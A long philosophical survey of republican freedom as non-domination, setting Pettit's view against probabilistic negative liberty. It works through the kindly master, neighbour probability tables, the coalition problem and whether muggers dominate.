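Moen argues that republicans would have to demand more protection than Pettit does to break the equivalence. Protecting people from one another means interfering with them, so beyond some point extra protection closes more options than it opens. A stricter republic might expect citizens to look for abuses of power and to disapprove of neighbours who would rather stay at home. Citizens would be safer from officials but would have fewer ways to live. The state would also favour one idea of a good life over others, which Pettit wants it to avoid. Moen concludes that Pettit can keep this neutrality only by promoting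 negative liberty as well.

This is a strong argument about institutions. Legislators can't find out which masters and neighbours are gentle, so they have to make rules for all of them, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether they worry about power or about its probable use. But the two theories still disagree about whether a particular neighbour makes a woman less free.

### A slave who might be lucky

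Pettit holds that slavery by its nature makes a person unfree. Goldwater points out that for Carter and Kramer, the slave's unfreedom depends on how likely his master is to interfere, so a slave could in principle avoid it by luck. Carter holds that "as a matter of empirical fact", people under domination always face a higher probability of constraint than they otherwise would, other things being equal.

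Someone under another's power may be able to do more than she could without it, as in two examples Boccacci takes from the philosopher Michael Harbour. If Mussolini made the trains run on time, as was said of him, some Italians may have been able to do more under his dictatorship than after it, because they could travel more reliably. The other example is a slave whose master rarely asks her to do anything and gives her plenty of resources to use as she likes. She has no working skills, and if somebody freed her she would be destitute and face continual interference. If she has 3.95 sequences out of 4 as a slave and would have 3 as a free woman, the arithmetic implies that freeing her would make her less free.

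Carter does not regard this as a defect. In Goldwater's summary, he argues that the opposition between slavery and freedom would be trivial if the connection between them were not empirical. If "unfree" meant "has a master", the claim that slavery makes people unfree would mean only that slaves have masters. An abolitionist who says that slavery destroys freedom seems to be claiming something worse. On Carter's view he is, and his claim is true of almost every slave who has ever lived, though there could be exceptions.

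Harbour's *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) rejects Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer but agrees with Pettit that domination sometimes leaves negative liberty intact. Harbour concludes that neither side's theory can account for the liberty people lose under domination.

Boccacci proposes keeping the negative definition of freedom but separating how much freedom a person has from how much that freedom is worth. A person who dislikes smoking may still value her freedom to smoke, because she likes the decision to be hers alone. Boccacci argues that a benevolent master can make a slave's freedom less valuable without reducing its quantity. If this is right, a slave with 3.95 sequences out of 4 may have a much bigger complaint than the loss of 0.05.

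## Does it make a person unfree to depend on another's goodwill?

Republicans object to measuring freedom by counting open sequences. The slave of a gentle master may have 3.95 sequences out of 4, but only for as long as his master allows it. Republicans think this dependence makes him unfree, and would do so even if he had all 4.

### Rome and the republican revival

The idea comes from ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person (*liber*) was a slave (*servus*), and being free meant much the same as being a citizen. The historian Quentin Skinner revived it through his work on Machiavelli and later republican writers. In *Thinking about Liberty*, Skinner (2022) presents freedom as independence from the arbitrary power of others, a further concept alongside Berlin's negative and positive liberty. Pettit built a political theory on the same idea. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person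 and Society*, Pettit (2024) recalls working with the criminologist John Braithwaite on an early version called "dominion". In *Liberdade como antipoder*, the Portuguese version of his article "Freedom as Antipower", Pettit (1996) describes free people as those who are not defenceless against someone else's interference. A year later he settled on "non-domination".

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines one agent as dominating another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Because the definition requires only the capacity to interfere, it covers a master who never interferes. Domination can also be partial, since it may extend only to certain choices. An employer may dominate a worker in what she says in public but have no power over where she lives.

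Pettit originally called power "arbitrary" when no institution forces its holder to track the interests of the people it interferes with, so that the holder can act at will and with impunity. But if my interests include keeping all my money, every tax is arbitrary. If only my legitimate interests count, we have to know what justice requires before we can say who is free, and Pettit wanted a definition that did not depend on a moral theory. He therefore later focused on who controls the interference. In the version that *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) calls standard, a person is free to do something or not to the extent that nobody else has the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in that choice. Republicans disagree about which checks amount to control but agree that the checks must hold whatever the powerful party comes to want.

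Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, doubt that the new word solves the problem. When Pettit says that citizens must control the state, he means they must share control equally, because no single citizen could control it personally and still live on equal terms with the rest. Carter and Shnayderman think this brings a moral requirement back into the definition.

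In his 2026 paper, Pettit writes of a power to interfere "at will, or more or less at will". He prefers the old word "independency" to Skinner's "independence", which suggests self-sufficiency. Pettit objects to depending on what someone else happens to want, but not to depending on farmers or the weather, as everybody does.

### The kindly master and the doorkeeper

The best-known argument that depending on another's goodwill makes a person unfree starts with a kindly master, whose slave can do as he wishes only because the master is willing to let him. Pettit concludes that the master ultimately controls what the slave does, and that nobody is free in a choice that someone else controls. Lovett and Pettit agree that this slave may be better off than a cruel master's slave, but they think he is dominated in the same sense.

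Pettit makes the same argument about a husband whose society gives him powers that his wife lacks, even if he wishes he didn't have them, and about an employer who can fire people for what they say about the government. Even if the employer lets everyone speak as they like at election time, on Pettit's view the employees have latitude but not liberty, because they are relying on the employer's indulgence.

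A defender of negative liberty can accept nearly all of this, including that the slave needs his master's permission and could lose it. But while the slave has permission to go out, he can go out. The argument still needs a reason to think that depending on permission is itself a loss of freedom.

Pettit looks for that reason in Berlin's own picture of freedom as a row of open doors. Suppose all the doors are open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes. Berlin's theory implies that you are free until he does. Pettit thinks that open doors are not worth much on these terms. He says the doorkeeper has *standby* control, meaning that he doesn't interfere but could if he wanted to. Pettit also points out that Berlin wrote that freedom requires room in which he is "legally accountable to no one for my movements". Someone who has to get past a doorkeeper is accountable to him,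 even if the doorkeeper always lets them through.

A driving instructor with a second brake pedal can stop the car at any point in a lesson, even if she never touches the pedal. It seems right to say both that she was in charge and that the learner drove wherever he liked. Berlin separated the question of who governs me from the question of interference, so he could agree that the instructor was in charge and still deny that she took away any of the learner's negative liberty.

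Pettit accepts that both Berlin's theory and the republican theory fit most of what people ordinarily say about freedom. But he argues that a theory should also explain why freedom matters and why it makes serious demands on institutions, and that the republican theory does this better. By that standard, the doorkeeper example has some force, because people campaigning for freedom have often wanted to get rid of the doorkeeper, as the American colonists did after Parliament repealed the Stamp Act.

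### Wanting less and flattering the powerful

Pettit has another argument, meant to show that Berlin's position is unstable. He models it on Berlin's own argument that a prisoner can't free himself by learning to enjoy prison life.

Suppose a hostile doorkeeper keeps one of the doors shut. You flatter him until he likes you, and he opens it. If open doors were enough for freedom, you would have freed yourself by flattering him. Pettit finds this as absurd as calling the contented prisoner free. He concludes that freedom requires the doors to stay open whatever you or anyone else wants, so no doorkeeper can have the power to close them.

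The two arguments look alike, but the flatterer has changed what would happen if he tried the door, while the contented prisoner has changed only himself and is still locked in. If a prisoner charms a guard into unlocking the gate and walks out for good, we can reasonably say that he talked his way to freedom. That sounds absurd only if the guard stays at the gate and can lock it again. So the argument seems to depend on the assumption that a friendly guard with a key makes people unfree, which is what Pettit was trying to show.

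The argument does show how much work it can take to keep a powerful person friendly, since the flatterer has to keep flattering the doorkeeper. If Carter and Kramer are right that their theory already accounts for this effort, the argument refutes only those versions of negative liberty on which freedom depends only on whether the doors are open right now.

### Two neighbours

The disagreement is easiest to see when two situations carry almost the same overall risk. Suppose you could live next to either of two strong men, each of whom would leave you alone unless he turned hostile.

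| | Neighbour 1 | Neighbour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he turns hostile | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Chance that someone then stops him | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Overall chance that he leaves you alone | 0.9905 | 0.991 |

The overall chance of being left alone is 0.99 + (0.01 × 0.05) with the first neighbour and 0.70 + (0.30 × 0.97) with the second. The difference is one in two thousand, so on a theory that considers only probable interference, the two men are practically equal. But the chance of interference given hostility, which Pettit writes as P(Int if A & H), is 0.95 for the first neighbour and 0.03 for the second. You are safe from the first because he is good-natured, and from the second, who is much nastier, because other people would stop him.

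Suppose you then argue with each neighbour about a hedge, and each has an even chance of turning hostile afterwards. Your chance of being left alone falls to 0.525 with the first neighbour but only to 0.985 with the second, so it would be wise to give way to the first. Carter and Kramer can take account of this too, since arguing about a hedge is one of the things you might want to do. To separate the theories completely, we have to assume that nothing you do would affect the first man's temper. It is then harder to say what you gain from the protection against the second man, beyond that one chance in two thousand. Republicans answer that your safety no longer depends on his mood, but people worried only about getting a broken arm may reasonably not care about that.

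The theories can also recommend different policies. Suppose a town can fund only one measure to make life beside the first neighbour safer. Anger counselling would cut his chance of turning hostile from 0.01 to 0.001, raising the overall chance of peace to 0.99905. A nearby police post would raise the chance of stopping him from 0.05 to 0.5, but the overall chance of peace only to 0.995. If only the probability of interference matters, the counselling is better. But it would not protect you if he turned hostile anyway, so a republican would choose the police post.

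Lovett and Pettit deny that this amounts to ignoring probability. They want protection to make non-interference as probable as possible in each scenario where someone has the power to interfere, however improbable that scenario is. Taken literally, this standard could justify spending almost any amount on guarding against people who will almost certainly never turn hostile. Republicans therefore need to say how much protection is enough.

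### From a dominated choice to a dominated person

Pettit answers this by changing the question from free choices to free persons. Domination in a choice may always be bad to some degree, but you have a small complaint at most if a friend can always decide which café table you sit at. Domination becomes clearly objectionable, he argues, when it reaches the *basic liberties*, the choices people need to live well in their society. Someone subject to another's unchecked power in these choices is a dominated person.

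Pettit rejects the alternative of adding up a person's undominated choices and calling them free when the total is high, partly because it would be very hard to measure and partly because some people would always score higher than others. In the republican tradition, being a free person is a status that citizens share equally. He quotes Cicero's remark that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all".

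Basic liberties therefore have to be choices that everyone can have at once. People can't all have the liberty to drive on whichever side of the road they like, because they would crash. A liberty to address an assembled audience at any moment would have little point, since nobody would enjoy speaking while everyone else was speaking too. Rules of the road and rules of debate turn these into liberties that people can share. Within those limits, Pettit wants the range of basic liberties to be as wide as possible. His examples include freedom of thought, speech, association, movement and occupation, along with the freedom to own and trade property. He leaves out more specific choices that follow from these, such as the freedom to express a particular opinion. None of his examples is specifically about the body, but someone who can break your arm can interfere with most of them.

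Laws and customs have to protect these liberties well enough to pass what Pettit calls the *eyeball test*. People pass if they can look one another in the eye without any good reason for fear or deference that comes from the other person's power to interfere. What counts as a good reason depends on local standards. A very timid person who avoids others' eyes may still pass, since he may have no good reason to fear them. Someone who defers to a rich uncle in the hope of a present can also pass, because he isn't deferring to the uncle's power to interfere with him.

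The test allows a good deal of inequality. Some people can travel by private plane while others take the bus, provided everyone's freedom to travel is secure. The law doesn't have to provide all the protection, either. Pettit thinks social pressure may sometimes be enough, as when everyone knows that a rich man would lose his reputation by bullying his neighbours.

Whether you have good reason to fear someone normally depends on how likely he is to harm you. If your first neighbour has less than a one per cent chance of hurting you, you might look him in the eye calmly, and his power would then pass the test even though republicans want to rule it out. Pettit's mention of deference helps here. You may have little reason to fear the man and still have good reason to keep him happy, since almost nobody would stop him if he turned on you. But if nothing you did could affect his temper, you would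 have no reason to defer to him either, and his power would still seem to pass the test.

### More and less domination

Choices and persons can be partly free. Pettit lists five ways in which one person's domination of another in a single choice can vary. The power may come from a moment's luck, as a mugger's does, or from a lasting inequality. Its holder may or may not be using it. It may allow them to remove an option, attach a heavy or light penalty to it, or misrepresent it. Using it may be more or less difficult and dangerous. Pettit also says that someone's ability to interfere varies with how "psychologically congenial" they find intrusion.

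That last variation is surprising, because if a master who hates bullying people is less able to bully them, then a kindly master dominates his slave less than a cruel one does. This conflicts with the kindly master argument, which was meant to show that goodwill doesn't reduce domination, though it makes some sense, since people find it hard to act against their character. Pettit could perhaps distinguish a master who doesn't want to interfere from one who would find it hard to interfere even if he wanted to, and say that only the second has less power, but the two would be difficult to tell apart in a real person.

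### Counting justified interference

Christian List and Laura Valentini think republicans are right to demand robust protection but wrong to make an exception for some kinds of interference. In *Freedom as independence* (2016), they argue that a person is free to do something only if there are robustly no relevant constraints on her doing it. They call this view "freedom as independence", though Skinner uses the same name for the republican view. *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016) explains how they arrive at their view by sorting theories of freedom according to two questions.

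| | Every relevant constraint counts | Some constraints are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Actual absence is enough | Freedom as non-interference | Robert Nozick, Ronald Dworkin |
| Absence must be robust | Freedom as independence | Freedom as non-domination |

List and Valentini test the theories in two ways. A theory of freedom should identify the constraints on action that call for justification, including those that would appear only if circumstances changed. It should also fit reasonably well with how people talk about freedom. They think the slave of a non-interfering master shows why freedom has to be robust, because his situation calls for justification even if his master is very unlikely to interfere, and almost anyone would call him unfree. But the first test favors theories that require robustness, because it already counts as a constraint something that would stop you only in other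 circumstances. Someone who thinks freedom depends on how probable interference is will want to know how likely those circumstances are.

The tests work better against exemptions. Suppose a court rightly sends a burglar to prison. Locking him up clearly needed a justification, even though it had one, and it would be odd to call him free. On List and Valentini's view, he has lost his freedom justifiably. Pettit also says that morally right interference can make a choice unfree, so he objects to their putting his theory in the right-hand column. They reply that nearly every democratic decision goes against what at least one citizen wants, so Pettit can't say that democratic laws leave everyone undominated unless he treats some of those wishes as illegitimate. Pettit does hold that a convict can keep the status of a free person in prison, as long as he lives under the same system of protection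 as everybody else. That may be sensible as a claim about his standing as a citizen, but "unfree" seems the more natural word for a man in a locked cell.

Dropping the exemption has a drawback for List and Valentini. Laws protect some people by constraining others, and List and Valentini count those constraints as losses of freedom too. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, argues that freedom as independence is impossible for this kind of reason, because it tries to avoid an unavoidable trade-off.

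Their view also has an awkward consequence in one of their own examples, which concerns the effect of the Patriot Act on Joe, a white Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota. The act gave the American government wide powers. Carter and Shnayderman compare Joe with Musa, a young Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. If freedom depends on the mere possibility of interference, the act affects both men's freedom equally. Carter and Shnayderman regard this as a defect, since the government is far more likely to use its powers against Musa. Pettit's distinction between two grounds for concern helps here, because Joe and Musa may have the same complaint about being under the power, while Musa has a much stronger complaint about the chance that officials will use it.

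### Is it the master's capacity, or slavery?

All these arguments rely heavily on the example of the slave. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's observation that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that there is more than enough to explain it. When we judge that a kindly master's slave is unfree, we may be reacting to the master's capacity to interfere, to the laws that make one human being the property of another, or to both.

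Carter and Shnayderman test this by taking a passage in which List and Valentini discuss the slave and changing the characters. The slave becomes an ordinary man called Mark, and the master becomes his wife, who could easily stab him with a kitchen knife once he falls asleep. Whether he gets his nap depends entirely on her. If her unused capacity were enough to make him unfree, he would be as unfree as the slave, which nobody believes. (Whether this shows that domination is inescapable is a question for the theory as a whole.)

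The law's permission can't fully explain the difference between Mark and a slave either. The law allows a master to hurt his slave and forbids Mark's wife to stab him. But Carter and Shnayderman point out that the law also allows Mark's wife to get into the bathroom before him, and his neighbour to mow the lawn while he is trying to sleep. These permitted ways of stopping him from doing what he wants don't make him anything like a slave.

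Law matters to slavery partly because it creates the master's capacity. An elderly slave owner in the American South might have been much weaker than the people he owned, but he could still have a runaway brought back from hundreds of miles away because, as Lovett and Pettit note, northerners enforced the Fugitive Slave Act. If the runaway reached Canada, the owner lost most of his power over the man, even if he still had legal title at home. This supports the republican view that capacity matters, since legal title alone gave the owner very little power.

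We can also imagine a case where the capacity to harm remains but the law does not. Suppose a shipwreck strands a master and his slave on an uninhabited island. No court will ever hear of them, but the master has the only gun and controls the only spring. He is as gentle as he was at home. The other man still seems unfree, although there is no longer a legal institution to explain why. Like a slave at home, and unlike Mark, he is under a power that is lasting, covers nearly everything he does, and could be used without punishment. He also has nowhere else to go, whereas Mark could leave his wife, who is also vulnerable to him when she sleeps.

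The island case therefore suggests that the institution isn't strictly necessary, but it doesn't show that any unused capacity to injure someone makes them unfree. Someone who thinks only probable interference makes people unfree can also deny that the man is unfree, because the gun will certainly never be used. In real life nobody could be that certain, and it is hard to know how much this affects our reaction to the story.

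The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke argues that domination requires a background that gives people unequal status, so the capacity to harm someone is not enough. In her example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slave owner. For a few minutes he could beat the owner to death, and nobody would stop him. Gädeke thinks it would be a mistake to call the robber the dominating party, since society's laws and customs still mark him as someone whom others may own. On her view, he has only an "opportunistic capacity to interfere".

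Pettit disagrees: he thinks a mugger can dominate his victim even if he has very little power overall. He can use his distinction between choices and persons to explain why the case seems odd. The robber dominates the owner in one choice for a few minutes, while slavery exposes the robber to other people's power in almost everything he does. This account of the robbery is reasonable, but it also means that the strong neighbour, if he catches the woman next door on an empty street, may dominate her for as long as it takes her to walk past him, which is a much smaller thing than having a master.

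## If the capacity to harm is enough, is anyone ever free?

Mark's wife could stab him while he naps, and almost everyone spends the day near somebody who could do something similar to them. Hobbes thought that without a government this would put everyone in danger. He wrote, in a line Simpson quotes, that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining forces with others. Governments make such killings rarer, but they can't take away people's ability to plot or to join forces. If exposure to an uncontrolled power is enough to make a person unfree, it is hard to see how anybody, even a king or a general, could be free.

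Republicans rely on the law to control what individuals can do to one another. Groups are harder to control, because police officers and judges could join them. In *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, Dowding explains that whoever you are and whatever you want to do, some set of other people could dominate you if they acted together, so it seems that nobody can ever have republican freedom.

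### Three masters and a village well

Simpson turned this worry into a detailed argument in 2017. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Other people dominate a person if they have the power to interfere with her and only their own restraint holds them back.
2. People who could act together have powers that none of them has alone, even before they organise.
3. Anyone who lives among other people lives among groups that could overpower her.
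4. Only other people could protect her, and they could combine against her too.
5. So everyone who lives among other people lives under domination.

Republicans mainly dispute the claim that unorganised people have powers together. Simpson defends it with a story about three masters who share a slave. None is strong enough to control the slave alone, but any two could together. One master wants to hurt the slave, but the other two are kind and refuse to help. Simpson thinks each of the kind masters plainly dominates the slave, because the attack would go ahead if either of them changed his mind.

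Now suppose that all three are kind. If one turned cruel, he still could not harm the slave, because the other two would refuse to help. The Can Do test changes one person's will at a time, so by that test nobody here has power over the slave. Simpson argues that the masters still dominate him as a group. The slave depends on their goodwill and would be wise to flatter them, and Pettit himself treats the need to keep powerful people happy as a mark of unfreedom. And if one master's kindness is not an external control, it is hard to see why the kindness of three should be.

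Simpson gives a more realistic example, set at a village well in rural India. Upper-caste villagers use the well too, and within living memory mobs have lynched Dalits, the people once called untouchables, for taking water from wells like it. A strong young Dalit with a knife comes to draw water. He could fight off a single attacker, but an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him, so his safety depends on the bystanders. In a second version of the example, everyone in the village has come to reject caste, and the young man pumps his water without a thought of danger. Only the villagers' moral convictions have changed. Simpson argues that if a master's kindness can't free his slave, those convictions can't free the Dalit either.

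Simpson therefore proposes a *Can Do Together* test for groups. People who could coordinate have the power to invade someone's choices if they would succeed in doing so by coordinating, supposing each of them willed it. Everything else is held fixed as far as possible, including the wills of everyone outside the group. They can have this power even if they have never thought of using it. The three kind masters have it over the slave, the reformed villagers have it over the Dalit, and the other passengers in a railway carriage probably have it over you.

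Simpson thinks republicans can't refuse to count powers that people hold only as a group, because Pettit relies on such a power to keep the state from dominating its citizens. No citizen can overthrow a government alone, so the power to resist it must belong to the citizens together, and they must have it before any uprising starts. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers who see a swimmer in trouble and could form a human chain to reach him. They have the power to save him even before they join hands. Republicans must therefore either accept that unorganised people can also have the power to attack a neighbour, or deny that they can have such powers and leave nothing to stop the state from dominating everyone.

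Simpson takes domination by a mob seriously even if the mob will never form. He argues that people in rich, stable countries underestimate how easy spontaneous group violence is because they rarely see it. Pettit can't dismiss the mob as unlikely either, since he holds that a power dominates however unlikely its use. Simpson concludes that republicans must give up their demand for external control and accept that even a free person relies partly on other people's self-restraint.

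### Wanting to attack someone is not enough

Lovett and Pettit accept much of this argument, including the claim that self-restraint is not the right kind of control. But they deny that people have a power together simply because they would succeed if they all joined in.

Their example is a woman who jogs along the same route through a city park every evening. Many people live near the route, and any two of them could overpower her, though none could do it alone. Suppose, in the case most favourable to Simpson, that two of these neighbours want to attack her and would gladly do it together. They still can't, because neither knows that the other is willing. They would have to know that they shared the wish, and know that they both knew it. They would also need a plan that was obvious to both of them, such as a time and place to wait for her. In a reasonably healthy society, a man would take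 a considerable risk just by asking his neighbour to help.

Lovett and Pettit call a group a *capable team* if its members would know about a shared wish as soon as they formed it, and would have a plan for acting on it, or at least a way of getting together to make one. They think such a team dominates people even while none of its members wishes them harm. In their example, an African American walks into a café in a southern state in the early twentieth century. No formal rule keeps him out, but all the customers are white, and each knows that if anyone tells him to leave, the rest will help to force him out. They dominate him even if they leave him alone. The customers in an ordinary café today could also throw you out if they all decided to, but they have no such understanding, so Lovett and Pettit think they don't dominate you.

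They give a similar answer about citizens and the state. In a healthy democracy, people expect others to back them if they protest against an abuse of power, and civic groups stand ready to organise resistance. The people can therefore act as a team against a tyrannical government. But they would be more likely to condemn anyone who tried to rouse them against a random individual.

This may be true of a random individual, but mobs seldom choose their victims at random. People who are ready to defend their constitution can be just as ready to back one another against an unpopular minority, so the habits that protect most citizens from a tyrant may not protect a Dalit at a well. Lovett and Pettit can say that the minority does live under domination there. That seems right, and it means that two people in the same café, under the same laws, may not be equally free.

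### Groups that could organise within minutes

Lovett and Pettit's reply works well for random pairs of neighbours, who would probably never discover that they shared a wish, but less well for the three masters, who presumably know one another and could quickly discover it by talking. Lovett and Pettit grant that the slave might then have good reason to fear the masters and defer to them. But they say that until the masters are in a position to act together, he has reason to fear only that they will acquire a power over him, which they do not yet have.

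This seems to conflict with the eyeball test, since the slave can't look his masters in the eye without reason for fear. Lovett and Pettit answer that the test shows only whether someone has enough protection against a power that already exists. They compare it to checking whether a child's spots have gone, which shows recovery from measles only if the child had measles.

The answer is consistent, but it weakens Pettit's argument about flattery, since here a slave has to flatter three men who, as a group, do not dominate him. It also seems to be more lenient towards groups than individuals. A man who needs a minute to fetch cartridges surely has the power to shoot someone, so it is odd if three men who need a minute to talk have no power to attack.

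Republicans would do better to rely on the most generous part of Lovett and Pettit's definition, which requires only that the members of a group would have a way to meet and make a plan. Three masters on a porch seem to meet this condition, and so might a group of drunken friends on a night bus. The jogger would still be free of most pairs of strangers, but she would be under the power of more groups than Lovett and Pettit suggest.

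Gregory (2023), in *Does the Kantian state dominate?*, describes three masters who each own a third of a slave and can interfere with him only when all three agree. Gregory thinks they dominate the slave together, and Lovett and Pettit could accept this, since joint owners presumably have a settled way of making decisions.

*Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett, 2019) uses game theory to determine when a group's power is real. In its model, two people can stop a third from doing something only if both take part. Suppose stopping her raises each person's payoff by 10, and taking part lowers a person's payoff by 1. Each cell gives the first person's payoff, then the second's.

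| | Second takes part | Second stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| First takes part | 9, 9 | −1, 0 |
| First stays at home | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both will take part if each expects the other to, but if each expects the other to stay at home, both will, even if stopping her were worth 10,000 to each of them. Ingham and Lovett hold that a group has the ability to interfere only if its members would act together when they all cared enough. The same two people could therefore have this ability in one town and lack it in another, depending on what they expect of each other. Strangers usually have even more trouble acting together, because they don't know one another's wishes and each may hope that somebody else will do the work.

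This explains why the segregated café is more dangerous than an ordinary one, but it also makes freedom depend on what people expect of one another. Dowding raises this objection to Pettit's original solution to the coalition problem, which was that only actual coalitions dominate people, not potential ones. Dowding argues that this solution makes domination depend on people's dispositions and expectations as well as their institutions.

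At the reformed village's well, for example, an angry villager would find nobody to help him, because the others have rejected caste. Their refusal is an external obstacle for him, but for the village as a whole it is only self-restraint. Whether the young Dalit has the protection republicans demand therefore seems to depend on whether we consider the villagers individually or together. If they all turned against the young Dalit at once, Lovett and Pettit could say that he was safe until the villagers learned that the others had turned too, but in a small village they might learn this quickly.

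Sandven (2020), in *Systemic domination, social institutions and the coalition problem*, thinks that conditions about what group members know exclude too much that republicans should criticise. He would instead ask how social institutions affect what people can feasibly do, alone or together. On this approach, Dalits in a village whose police ignored attacks on them could presumably count as dominated even before any villager knew what the others wanted.

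### Does a mugger dominate his victim?

None of this helps with lone attackers, since a man with a gun can rob people in a park on his own. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, asks when such a man begins to dominate someone. If he does so only when he points the gun at them, domination seems to be little more than interference. If he does so earlier, because he could point it at them, then he also seems to dominate a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. Pettit's conditions narrow this down a little by requiring that the mugger has brought his gun and knows that somebody is there to rob. He therefore doesn't dominate a person hiding behind a tree, but he still dominates the sunbather in plain view.

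Lovett and Pettit accept that an armed mugger who finds you alone in a park at night dominates you, whether or not he uses his power, but only while the encounter lasts.

Gädeke thinks the mugger, like the escaped slave who robs a slave owner, has only an opportunity to interfere. Domination requires a *robust* capacity, one that survives changes in circumstances because a society's norms and practices support it. She compares a man who could rape a woman in a society where the sexes are equal with one who could do so in a sexist society. In the equal society, he can succeed only while nobody else is around to stop him. In the sexist society, where the courts almost never convict, he will get away with it even if other people are there and somebody calls the police. Gädeke says the man in the sexist society dominates the woman whether or not he ever attacks her, because everyone who goes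 along with the sexist norms helps give him his power.

In a society that tolerates the mugging of women, a mugger dominates the women he has noticed in the park. He could shoot the men too, but he doesn't dominate them, because the authorities would punish him for it. Women he hasn't noticed are still under what Gädeke calls *systemic* domination, because the norms that tolerate mugging women lower their standing even when no particular man has power over them.

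This explains why a robbery seems so different from a lifetime in slavery, but it has an awkward result. Gädeke imagines an ordinary criminal who is too clever for the police to catch. She says he is a physical threat to everyone in the park but dominates none of them. Yet he might be able to attack them for years without punishment, which is much of what republicans find objectionable about masters. *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* argues instead that the source of domination can be personal as well as social.

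Gädeke allows one possible exception. Domination without any wider social support might be imaginable, she says, on an isolated island with only two inhabitants, like the shipwrecked master and his slave. Social structures may matter mainly because, almost everywhere else, they are what makes one person's power over another last. (Gädeke also thinks that domination would be endemic without any law, because lawlessness itself regularly gives the forceful power over everybody else.)

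Nobody in this dispute doubts that the mugger wrongs the people he robs. Gädeke worries that if we call every attacker a dominator, we will come to see domination as the work of a few wrongdoers and overlook the norms that make some people easy victims.

### How remote can a threat be?

The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a more remote threat than a mugger in the same park. In his example, a former Soviet general in Ukraine kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s and maintained them as a hobby. The general never used them, and Gaus had never heard of him. Gaus admits that he would have been a little less secure than he thought, but finds it absurd to say that his freedom would have increased when the general gave up the missiles.

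The general isn't a potential coalition, because he already has the missiles and can launch them. Lovett, in earlier work, and the philosopher Christopher McCammon would exclude him for a different reason. They hold that domination arises only within social relationships, where people have to take one another into account. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, replies that having to take a powerful person into account is a common symptom of domination, but people can be dominated without it. The general's potential victims would have reason to worry about what he wanted if they found out about him, but they depend on him even before they find out.

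Bryan accepts that the general makes people unfree and sets other limits on which threats count. Somebody must be able to carry out the threat intentionally, so earthquakes don't count. It must be able to undermine a person's status as a citizen, which excludes interference with most trivial choices. It must also be possible in a world reasonably like ours, without different laws of nature or a complete change in human psychology. None of these limits excludes a threat merely because it is far away or very unlikely.

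Bryan argues that the result is less absurd if we treat remote threats as a test of institutions. If a general can keep nuclear missiles as a hobby, governments have failed to control dangerous weapons and to keep track of old ones. Bryan applies the same reasoning to an example from Paul Sagar, a critic of republicanism, in which the oil exporters' organisation OPEC could raise its prices dramatically and harm people worldwide. Sagar thinks it implausible that this mere possibility makes everyone unfree, but Bryan accepts it as a reason to reform the global economy.

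The advice about missiles is sensible, but someone who cared only about probable interference would give it too, since even a small chance of a nuclear strike is worth preventing. It also doesn't answer Gaus's objection. Bryan wants to treat remote threats as a sign of how healthy institutions are rather than as a test of whether people are free, but also says that the general does make people unfree. Gaus could agree that the missiles revealed weak institutions and still deny that they made him less free.

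### A stranger on the pavement

Most people who could injure you are ordinary people. Suppose a stranger is walking towards you beside a busy road. He could push you in front of a lorry before anyone could stop him, just as you could push him. By the Can Do test he has this power over you, and he doesn't need anyone's help to use it. Simpson would say that you are relying on the stranger's self-restraint, and that a sensible theory of freedom has to allow for this. Gädeke would say that he has an opportunity to hurt you but doesn't dominate you, provided that society doesn't let people like him attack people like you with impunity.

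Bryan would ask whether the law and other institutions protect people well enough from attacks like this one. Pettit's answer is similar. He can't easily deny that the stranger has the power to push you, since the stranger is close enough and knows he could, but he can say that the threat of punishment protects you well enough for you to look the stranger in the eye without good reason for fear.

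Ingham and Lovett explain how punishment could do this without making an attack physically impossible. A person might conceivably want to keep his housemate indoors so badly that he would go to prison for it. They call this possibility *ignorable* if nobody would behave differently once it became common knowledge that he isn't like that. Housemates normally pass this test. Bandits on a lawless road don't, because travellers would act differently if they knew that nobody they met would rob them. The stranger on the pavement passes too, since you would presumably walk on as before if everyone knew he would never push you.

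Ingham and Lovett's answer is the most precise of these, but it depends heavily on what people assume. A tenant who doesn't know that her landlord has a spare key would behave no differently if everyone knew that he would never come in at night. By their test, then, the landlord doesn't seem to dominate her, whereas Pettit thinks that a power can dominate people who don't know about it.

Ingham and Lovett also deny that a danger is ignorable just because it is improbable. They give the example of a wife who is certain her husband would never use his legal power to stop her from working. Employers may still hesitate to hire her because they are less sure of him. So his power can hold her back even if he is very unlikely to use it.

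But improbability does seem to matter with the stranger. The law can't deter someone who doesn't mind prison, but such people are so rare that people mostly ignore the chance of meeting one on the pavement. If there were many more of them, you would keep away from the kerb. By Ingham and Lovett's test, the stranger would then dominate you, though he would be no stronger or more hostile than before and the law would still forbid him to touch you.

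## Is the wrong a loss of freedom or a loss of equal standing?

A stranger on the pavement could push you in front of a lorry, but you could do the same to him. This symmetry matters greatly to Niko Kolodny, who argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that when people object to another person's superior power, they are objecting to being ranked beneath that person.

Kolodny accepts that people also have a complaint about danger. They have rights against *invasion*, his word for others using their body or property without permission. But he thinks republicans have confused this complaint with the one about rank. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi 2025) quotes his description of domination as an "unstable amalgam" of the two. According to Pettit, Kolodny grants that exposure to someone else's power may be objectionable, but finds subordination more obviously so. This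 seems right about the extreme cases, since most people tolerate living near others who could injure them, but hardly anyone would tolerate having a master.

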